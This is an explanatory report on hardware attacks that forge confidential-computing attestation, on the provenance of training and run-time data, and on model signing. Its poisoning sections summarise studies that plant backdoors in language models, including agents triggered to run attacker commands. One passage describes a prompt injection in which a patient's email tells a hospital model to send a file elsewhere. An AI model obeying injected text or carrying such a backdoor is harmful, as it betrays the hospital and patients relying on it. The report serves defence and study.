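| First | 0 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| Second | 1 | 27fe | e803 |
| Third | 0 | 9c41 | 51ba |

Someone who sees deterministic ciphertexts can tell when two encrypted values are equal, even though they can't decrypt them. That can be enough to steal a key, because some programs read different values from memory depending on the key's bits.

An attacker can see the ciphertexts by putting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises TEE.fail, an attack the team published in October 2025. It was the first of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They also needed control of the host's operating system. They worked out a secret key by recognising repeated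 ciphertexts while an Intel processor signed a single report.

Intel processors use this key to certify the other keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. With a copy, the team could certify their own signing keys and produce a report with any contents on any computer. This attack forges the report itself, unlike the relay attacks on attested TLS, which passed on a genuine report from the wrong machine. The machine they took the key from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a rule that rejects old firmware would not have excluded it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level.

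The attack also defeats GPU attestation without touching the GPU's memory. The CPU's evidence ties the GPU's report to the server, so once the team could forge that evidence, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a chat interface for a language model this way, with no TEE protection. A hospital using such a service would see both the CPU and GPU checks pass while the operator could read every record.

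On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's optional "ciphertext hiding" did not prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus. Without ciphertext hiding, an attacker may not need such a device. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploited SEV-SNP's encryption from the hypervisor, which can move encrypted pages around in memory.

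Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms involved and leaves the company's policy on physical attacks unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. Processors already in data centres will therefore stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

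TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack from September 2025 on SGX servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap also cost under $1,000, and yielded a signing key in under 45 minutes.

### Old data that passes as new

The page-ownership checks in TDX and SEV-SNP stop a malicious hypervisor from restoring old data, but a device on the memory bus bypasses these checks. The processor can decrypt what it reads but cannot check whether the data is current.

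In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that discards selected writes to memory, so the processor reads the old ciphertext as if it were new. The parts cost $159, not counting labour or the research needed to design it. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. The rest of the attack is done in software and requires control of the host.

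On TDX, the team used discarded writes to corrupt the page tables of a virtual machine they controlled, which let that machine reach any address in the server's memory. What they could do next depended on which of two integrity modes the processor was using.

In logical integrity, the default, the processor marks each block of memory as belonging to a protected virtual machine or not, and refuses access to software that doesn't match the mark. In cryptographic integrity, the processor also stores a short code with each block, calculated from the block's contents and a secret key. If someone changes the block without the right key, the code no longer matches.

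| DDRop result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another virtual machine's memory | Works | Not shown |
| Switching another virtual machine to debug mode | Works in about half of attempts | Prevented |
| Giving a rogue virtual machine a trusted machine's measurement | Works | Works |

Debug mode let the hypervisor copy the victim's memory unencrypted. The team then restored the original settings, so the victim kept running and its attestation still looked normal.

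Cryptographic integrity codes do not prevent the forged measurement, because the rogue machine's records are encrypted with its own key and its changes therefore carry valid codes. The processor then signs a report that describes trusted software, although the machine is running whatever the attacker chose. The signing key never leaves the processor, so revoking stolen keys does not stop the attack. The codes also cannot detect a dropped write, because the old data still matches its code.

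DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD, but the team forged reports only on Intel TDX. They told both companies before publishing.

Battering RAM, an earlier attack on DDR4, made two addresses refer to the same memory, so an attacker could read and rewrite protected data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that changes in DDR5 blocked this method and that DDRop uses a different one. Intel (2025) recommends cryptographic integrity as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This feature is available on 5th-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

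Software can also leave stale data in memory. *CacheWarp* describes how a hypervisor could undo a confidential virtual machine's recent writes on SEV-SNP by discarding them from the processor's cache before they reached memory.

### Start-up that leaves memory unprotected

When the server starts, AMD's security processor creates the table of page owners and must send it to memory through the chip's internal network, which the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and hypervisor help configure. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by a group at ETH Zurich, traces a family of attacks to this arrangement. The arrangement was reasonable when everyone trusted the BIOS and hypervisor, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from both.

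In *Mior* (2026), the group redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections.

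The team used this to switch on debugging in a confidential virtual machine and read and write its memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent either attack.

The researchers call Mior software-only because nobody has to attach a probe or open the server. The attacker must control the hypervisor and BIOS, and the server must have a device such as a graphics card, as AI servers usually do. An outsider might also gain this control, since someone who breaks into the management controller may be able to install a modified BIOS.

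The team ran Mior on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them. AMD lists security firmware for Mior, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. Operators then have to get the BIOS update from their server maker and install it.

Mior is one of five attacks from ETH Zurich on how SEV-SNP's security processor uses memory.

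- RMPocalypse (2025) corrupted the table of page owners while the security processor was setting it up. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives its severity as 6.0 out of 10.
- Fabricked prevented some of the table's contents from reaching memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates it 5.9.
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the security processor into writing the attacker's values to the chip's internal controls.
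- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the security processor read old data from memory while newer data was still in the CPU's cache.
- Mior redirected the writes to a device that could answer the security processor's checks.

Those severity scores look moderate partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. That requirement is little reassurance on a confidential server, which is supposed to protect data from its administrator, among others.

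AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard the Staleus attack is to carry out. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes practical exploitation as dependent on a race condition and precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. Their working attack is better evidence here than AMD's general judgement of difficulty.

The fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which suggests AMD may have to keep repairing individual flaws until it changes the design. The researchers want chip makers to rethink the whole design of these internal networks.

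Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, steals data but does not forge attestation reports. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key, but they had modified the test machine's operating system to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another way to pause it then. AMD issued microcode for Skyfall in August and planned platform firmware for November.

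### Whether physical access should count

AMD treats Staleus as a flaw within SEV-SNP's scope because it needs only a malicious hypervisor. Interposer attacks, by contrast, need physical access, and Intel, AMD and Arm all responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it said that its server memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Intel assigned no vulnerability numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM.

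De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians and contractors can reach the racks. Someone could also install an interposer during delivery, or a government could compel the provider to give it access. Chuang and colleagues see the same mismatch in practice, because the processors' designers rely on the operator for physical security while many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

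How much this matters depends on the operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker there would have to bring in the equipment, install it and leave without anyone reporting it. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that produces a valid report, so the attacker may own the server and work on it at home. The post, written by someone who works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, says the problem applies to Ritual too.

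The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary was a bad goal. Glaze sees the technology as useful because it makes compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". TEE.fail has made even this more modest aim harder to achieve by lowering the price of the equipment needed for an attack.

The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents, so it is hard to call TEE.fail a broken promise. But a hospital that buys a confidential service because it doesn't trust the operator probably has less protection than it thinks. Vendors can sometimes mitigate attacks they consider out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers firmware updates against another physical attack on its security processor, even though it places that attack outside the threat model.

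### Memory that can detect old data

Counters could address both deterministic encryption and missing freshness. The processor would keep a counter for each block of memory, raise it at every write, and use it both to encrypt the block and to calculate the block's authentication code. If a write raises the counter from 8 to 9 but an interposer discards the new data, the block in memory still has the code for 8. When the processor next reads the block, it checks the code using 9 and detects the mismatch.

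The processor doesn't have room for all the counters, so they have to be stored in memory as well, where an attacker could replace them with old copies. An integrity tree lets the processor detect this. The processor calculates a code for each group of counters, then a code for each group of those codes, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. It keeps the root on the chip, so replacing any counter with an old copy would cause a mismatch somewhere on the path to the root.

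Protecting more memory requires more checks and more storage. With 64-byte blocks and groups of eight, protecting 512 megabytes takes eight levels, while one terabyte takes twelve. Without caching, one read from that terabyte could require up to twelve further checks. Storing an eight-byte code for every block in the terabyte would take up 128 gigabytes.

SGX on older desktop processors protected against replay, but only for up to 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel moved to deterministic encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. A hospital's language model might need tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so going back to the old limit isn't practical. Building a replay-protection tree that is fast enough at this size is still a research problem. Any solution would need new processors and would not fix Mior, which interferes with the rules about who may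 write to memory.

### Recovery after a key is exposed

Revoking a stolen attestation key helps only after somebody discovers the theft. That could take months, because a report signed with a copied key looks the same as a genuine one.

An operator can also give an Intel server a new identity by factory resetting it. This invalidates statements that tie the operator to the old identity, but it helps only if verifiers require a current statement. The reset achieves little if the attacker still has physical access to the server, because TEE.fail could extract the new key in about another 15 minutes.

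The customer also has to replace every secret it released to the machine. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single machine on Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and obtained the master key that all the network's validating machines shared. Replacing such a key protects new data, but anyone who has the old key and saved the old encrypted data can still read that data. To recover safely, the hospital would have to treat every record sent since it was last sure of the server as possibly disclosed.

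Mior and DDRop do not depend on stolen attestation keys, so recovering from them is different from recovering from key theft. A verifier can reject firmware older than the version that fixes Mior, but it has no equivalent version to require for DDRop's forged measurement.

### Evidence of where a machine stands

Existing processors cannot keep out someone with an interposer, so customers need to know whose building the server is in. A standard TDX report doesn't include this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual employee's post points out that someone could run that firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

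Several remedies were available or in development when the post appeared.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A list of approved processors | The customer accepts only machines that it knows are in secure places | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Microsoft's certificates on Azure | Microsoft vouches that the machine is in Azure | Outsiders cannot match Microsoft's own layer of software to its published source |
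| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor | Intel had not released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent |
| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses check which provider has a particular processor | Checking every processor by hand does not scale |

To use this evidence, the hospital has to trust whoever vouches for the machine, which is some of the trust that attestation was supposed to remove. The evidence also has to predate any theft of the processor's key. Someone who copied an approved processor's key last year can sign reports from anywhere, and they will appear to come from the approved building.

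Using more operators makes secrets less safe. If the hospital gives five operators the same records, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing them, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%.

### What a valid report supports today

Every attack in the table also needs control of the host's software, which an ordinary tenant does not have.

| Attack | Missing guarantee | Further access and cost | Most serious result | Products | Vendor's response |
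|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Encryption that does not repeat | Physical, under $1,000 | Forged SGX reports | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Encryption that does not repeat | Physical, under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and unprotected GPU work that passed attestation | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Freshness | Physical, about $50 | Access to protected memory | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Out of scope |
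| DDRop (2026) | Freshness | Brief physical access, $159 | A trusted measurement for a rogue virtual machine on TDX | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Existing policies exclude physical attacks |
| Staleus (2026) | A consistent view of memory | None | Access to an attested virtual machine's memory | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as in scope, advisory issued |
| Mior (2026) | Complete initialisation | BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | A trusted measurement for a rogue virtual machine | AMD Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware from August, platform update planned for December |
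| Skyfall (2026) | Removal of leftover data | None | A disk-encryption key | AMD EPYC | Microcode in August, platform update planned for November |

A hospital that receives a valid report today can conclude that a genuine processor loaded the listed software, provided that nobody has physically tampered with the server and that its firmware has the latest fixes. The hospital can't rule out physical tampering from the report. To enforce the firmware condition, its verifier should reject AMD machines without the fixes for Staleus and Mior, even though this may exclude many servers until their makers deliver the updates.

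The hospital also shouldn't treat a valid GPU report as a backup if the CPU's evidence might be forged. It may reasonably accept the remaining physical risk if the server belongs to a large cloud company that vouches for its own machines. If the hospital knows nothing about who has the server, or fears that the operator would open the case, a valid report is not enough reason to send patient records.

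## Establishing the origin and integrity of data

A server that passes every attestation check will process a forged record the same way as a genuine one. The hospital therefore needs separate evidence about its data, and the company that trained the model needs evidence about the training set.

People who ask whether data is "authentic" may be asking any of four questions. The table applies them to a blood test result.

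| Question | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has the data changed? | A hash that the laboratory published earlier | The result was wrong before the laboratory hashed it |
| Who supplied it? | The laboratory's digital signature | Someone else used the laboratory's key |
| What process produced it? | A provenance record, signed at each step, of the sample, the instrument and later corrections | Someone left out a step or entered a false one |
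| Is it true? | None of the above, though a second blood test could help | The second test may repeat the error |

If a nurse labels a tube of blood with the wrong patient's name, the test result's hash, signature and provenance record can all pass verification even though the result is wrong for the named patient.

Provenance records are still useful after someone discovers an error. If a laboratory learns that one instrument was out of adjustment from Monday to Wednesday, it can use the records to find every result from that instrument on those days.

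### Merkle trees

A single hash of a whole training set reveals any change, but checking one file against it requires all the others. Publishing a separate hash for every file avoids this, but a million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. It works like the integrity trees that can protect memory, but here the publisher hashes files, combines the hashes in pairs and signs the root.

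With eight files, h₃ is the hash of file 3 and h₁₂ is the hash of h₁ and h₂ joined together. To prove that file 3 belongs to the set, the publisher supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The person checking hashes file 3 and calculates:

- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the signed root, file 3 is in the set. The proof needs three hashes for a set of eight files, because 2³ = 8. For a million files it needs 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes per hash that is 640 bytes. For a billion files it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

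Proving that a file is absent takes a little more work. If the publisher sorts the files by hash, it can show that the missing file's hash would fall between two neighbouring entries. A patient could use such a proof to check that a scan is not in a training set, but the proof would cover only an exact copy, because a cropped version of the scan has a different hash.

### From collection to loading

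A training set passes through several hands before a model learns from it, and its authenticity can be lost at each stage.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A web page changes after someone selects it | The address, the download time and a hash of the downloaded file |
| Licensing | The terms change, or someone licenses work they do not own | A dated copy of the terms, and the name of whoever granted them |
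| Cleaning | A program crops or rewrites a file, so the original hash no longer matches | Hashes from before and after, with the program's version and settings |
| Labelling | A worker enters a wrong label, by mistake or on purpose | Each label, signed by the worker, with the instructions the worker followed |
| Storage | An insider replaces a file | A signed log that allows additions but no deletions |
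| Loading | The training program reads an old copy or skips the hash check | The root that the program checked, and a list of the files it read |

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May 2025 as joint guidance with security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, asks organisations to sign the original data and to have each person who revises it sign the revision. If someone resizes an image permanently, the new version should become a separate entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.

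The chain of provenance probably breaks most easily during data cleaning, because cleaning legitimately changes many files. A hash cannot distinguish a harmless crop from a forgery. But if the organisation keeps the original file and the cleaning program, an auditor can rerun the program and compare the results, provided it gives exactly the same output each time.

Labels are harder to check, since nobody can recalculate a person's judgement. A signature identifies the worker who supplied a label. A second person can label a sample of the files to give some evidence of accuracy.

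### Web datasets that change after publication

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this by buying expired web domains and replacing the images on them. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different images.

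Researchers examined ten datasets and found that, for many of them, $60 a year would buy enough domains to control at least 0.01% of the images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

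The team also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The domains for these images would have cost $1,000. The model put a chosen picture in the category the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts. The team found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Wikipedia has a different weakness because many training sets use its regular snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article shortly before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot permanently, even if editors remove it from the website an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this, and blocks on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attack well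 below these figures.

After the team warned the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. However, three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no such hashes.

Hash checks also reject much of the data in datasets of this kind. One set from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, but a strict check would discard them all. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

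Hashes also don't prevent a dishonest publisher from giving different customers different versions of the list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log, like the ones that record website certificates, so everyone can check that they have the same version.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

A document that was malicious when the developer first collected it will still match its hash. Large training sets used to give developers some reassurance, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data.

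Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the models write gibberish.

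The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable loss of quality.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

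This result weakens the government guidance's advice to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and was just as vulnerable. Further training on only clean data may help more, since in a separate experiment it gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all.

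*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures that difficulty for public comments on websites. The researchers took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, simulated adding text to the comments, and ran the pages through the filters that produced Dolma 3, an open training set.

| Stage | Share that passes |
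|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. The same text in online adverts would not enter the data, because Common Crawl saves pages before the adverts load. The team posted nothing on real websites, and defences against automated comments could lower the success rate.

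They also tested the effect of poisoning on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, using text that favoured one company over a competitor. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points remained. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

Model size had the opposite effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests made the 4-billion-parameter agent produce the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at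 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

That 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. The attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and making a model take harmful actions may require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish. But both studies of backdoors found that larger models were no safer, so developers can't rely on model size to protect against these attacks.

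Provenance records can help in ways that hashes cannot. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of the same page taken at different times. If a developer later finds that a source was malicious, good records also let them identify everything that came from it. Removing that data's effect from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining it.

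### Signed capture and content credentials

A camera or instrument can create a provenance record when it captures data. The main standard for images and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls these records content credentials.

1. The camera hashes the picture and adds details such as the time and the camera model.
2. It signs the hash and the details with a private key. The signed record is called a manifest.
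3. If someone crops the picture, the editing program adds a new manifest, with a new hash and a reference to the old manifest.
4. A viewer checks the hashes and signatures, and follows the certificates to an approved authority.

C2PA (2025) maintains one list of approved certificate authorities and another of services that provide trusted time stamps. The time stamps let a viewer confirm that the camera's certificate was still valid when the camera signed the picture.

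The same method would work for a hospital scanner or blood analyser. The instrument should also number its readings and sign each number together with its reading, so that a repeated reading shows up as a duplicate number and a removed one as a gap.

In September 2025, photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign a picture it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Horshack put an image file from another camera on the Z6 III's memory card and combined it with a black frame using the multiple-exposure function. The camera signed the result with a valid certificate. The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera's software used it on the wrong picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later example with an AI-generated image.

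Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel reported that existing users could still sign pictures as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's online service, and that online checking tools still accepted pictures from cameras with revoked certificates.

This is partly because of how the standard treats old signatures. C2PA says viewers can keep validating a manifest indefinitely, even after the certificate has expired or been revoked. That makes sense for an expired certificate, because a genuine photograph is still genuine after the certificate expires. C2PA also allows revocation to apply only to signatures from certain dates, which would help if someone stole a key on a known day. It helps less with a flaw like Nikon's, because genuine and false pictures may have been signed on the same dates. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon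 revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon said the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

Attackers can also extract a camera's private key and sign any picture with it. If each camera has its own key, a stolen key makes only that camera's signatures untrustworthy.

Cryptography cannot stop a genuine camera from photographing a staged scene. The signature, time and location may all be correct even if the people in the picture are actors. If the camera also measured distance, the record might reveal that it had photographed a flat screen, but not that the people in a scene were acting. The government guidance warns that content credentials alone do not show whether content is "true".

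Credentials can also be lost before anyone sees them. Make Influence, a marketing company, says that most large social platforms remove C2PA data from uploaded files, sometimes after using it to add their own label. Indicator tested such labels in March 2026 by posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

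Some of the failures may occur because platforms check for different kinds of metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta marks these images with a field from IPTC's standard. The absence of credentials or an "AI" label therefore doesn't establish whether a picture is genuine or artificial. A developer who needs provenance should get the original file from its source instead of a copy from social media.

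### Data that arrives at run time

A model in use also reads data that was not in its training set. The hospital's system might retrieve a treatment guideline from a website and use the laboratory's database as a tool to get recent test results.

A secure connection shows which server sent the guideline, but not whether someone has changed the text on that server. The hospital could approve a page in January and unknowingly use a different version in June, much as in split-view poisoning. To prevent this, the hospital can store the approved version with its hash and an expiry date.

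A laboratory can sign each test result together with a fresh nonce and the hospital's request, so that nobody can substitute another patient's result. If the hospital also records the hash of every document and tool output used to write a summary, it can later find all the summaries that relied on a withdrawn guideline.

Text from a verified source can still contain hostile instructions. For example, a genuine email from a patient might tell a hospital's model to send the patient's file to another address. The model receives the email and the hospital's instructions as one sequence of tokens, and may obey both. This attack is called prompt injection, and a valid signature on the email would not prevent it.

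The program around the model can track where each piece of text came from and limit the actions that text can trigger. For example, it might let the model summarise an email but require a member of staff to approve any message the model sends because of that email. Hu and colleagues recommend similar limits on agents, including isolation from the rest of the computer and approval for risky commands. These limits also provide some protection if the model has a backdoor.

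Run-time data can also become misleading without any attack. The NSA gives the example of a data source that changes from miles to kilometres. In the hospital, the laboratory might switch its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A normal reading of 99 would then become 5.5, which a model built for the old unit would treat as dangerously low. Recording the unit in the signed data would let the program detect the change.

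The speed of a change in a system's data or performance is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The NSA suggests that gradual changes usually point to natural drift and abrupt ones to an attack. However, a change of units is abrupt but not malicious, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

### Government advice and actual practice

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) names defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers of the joint guidance. The guidance lists ten practices, which include provenance records, hashes, signatures, access controls, encryption, secure storage and deletion, and regular risk assessments. It recommends signatures that can resist quantum computers, and secure enclaves for processing sensitive data.

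For datasets that consist of web addresses, the guidance asks publishers to supply a hash of every file and users to discard any file that fails the check. It also urges organisations to require suppliers to certify that their data or models are free from known compromised data. This gives organisations someone to hold responsible, but because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier could sign it honestly without ever having checked for poisoning.

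The advice is weaker for general web crawls, which have no original approved version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many websites, but an attacker who can post comments automatically could meet that test. They also advise organisations that cannot examine the data properly not to use web crawls. Developers of large language models are unlikely to follow that advice, because web crawls supply most of their training text.

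There is little public evidence on how closely practice follows the guidance, and some of it predates the guidance. Carlini and colleagues found that publishing hashes often achieved little. Two older face datasets included hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

In a more recent example, Graf and colleagues tested Dolma 3, whose filters judge each page as a whole and do not separate the site's own text from comments by strangers. They could do this because Dolma 3 is unusually open. Companies that keep their training data secret may have better controls, but their customers can't run the same test.

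## Signing model weights and releasing them to attested machines

Training produces files of weights, which the model's owner distributes to the machines that will run the model. A signature lets anyone who loads those files check who published them and whether they have changed since they were signed. It does not keep the weights secret, so an owner who wants to license a model without giving it away also has to encrypt the files and control which machines get the key.

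### Signing a model

A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the owner signed only the weights, an attacker could alter the tokenizer and make the model produce nonsense. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a signing format that covers the whole folder. The owner signs a manifest that lists every file with its hash (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

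The owner can sign the weights with a long-lived private key, but then has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process.

1. The training program hashes every file and writes the manifest.
2. It logs in under the company's identity and gets a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
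3. It signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log, which returns a proof of the entry.
4. Before loading the model, the user hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof.

| Step | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Changing or swapping one file unnoticed | An attacker replaces the manifest too |
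| Signature and certificate | Passing off another manifest as the owner's | Someone signs through the owner's account |
| Log entry | Signing in the owner's name in secret | The owner never reads the log |
| Check at load time | Changes during download or storage | Someone alters the weights in memory later |

The user has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise an attacker could alter the model, sign it under their own name and pass the check. The check also has to happen before the program opens the files, because some model formats can run code when loaded. Users can leave verification to the model hub, the website that distributes the model, but then they have to trust the hub. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

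### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries but from which it cannot secretly remove any. The log is a Merkle tree, so a short proof is enough to show that it contains a particular signature. A similar proof shows that nobody has rewritten its history. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with root h₁₂₃₄, and has eight today. The operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, the combined hash of the four new entries, and anyone who saved yesterday's root calculates:

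today's root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the operator had changed or deleted an old entry, the result would not match the root it now publishes. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent watchers need to compare the roots they receive.

Even with the log, a rogue employee can sign an altered model through the company's account, and users would accept the valid signature. But because users would reject a signature with no log entry, the employee has to leave a public record. A company that monitors the log for its own name will find the release it did not authorize. If nobody monitors the log, the entry helps only investigators afterwards.

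### What a signature leaves out

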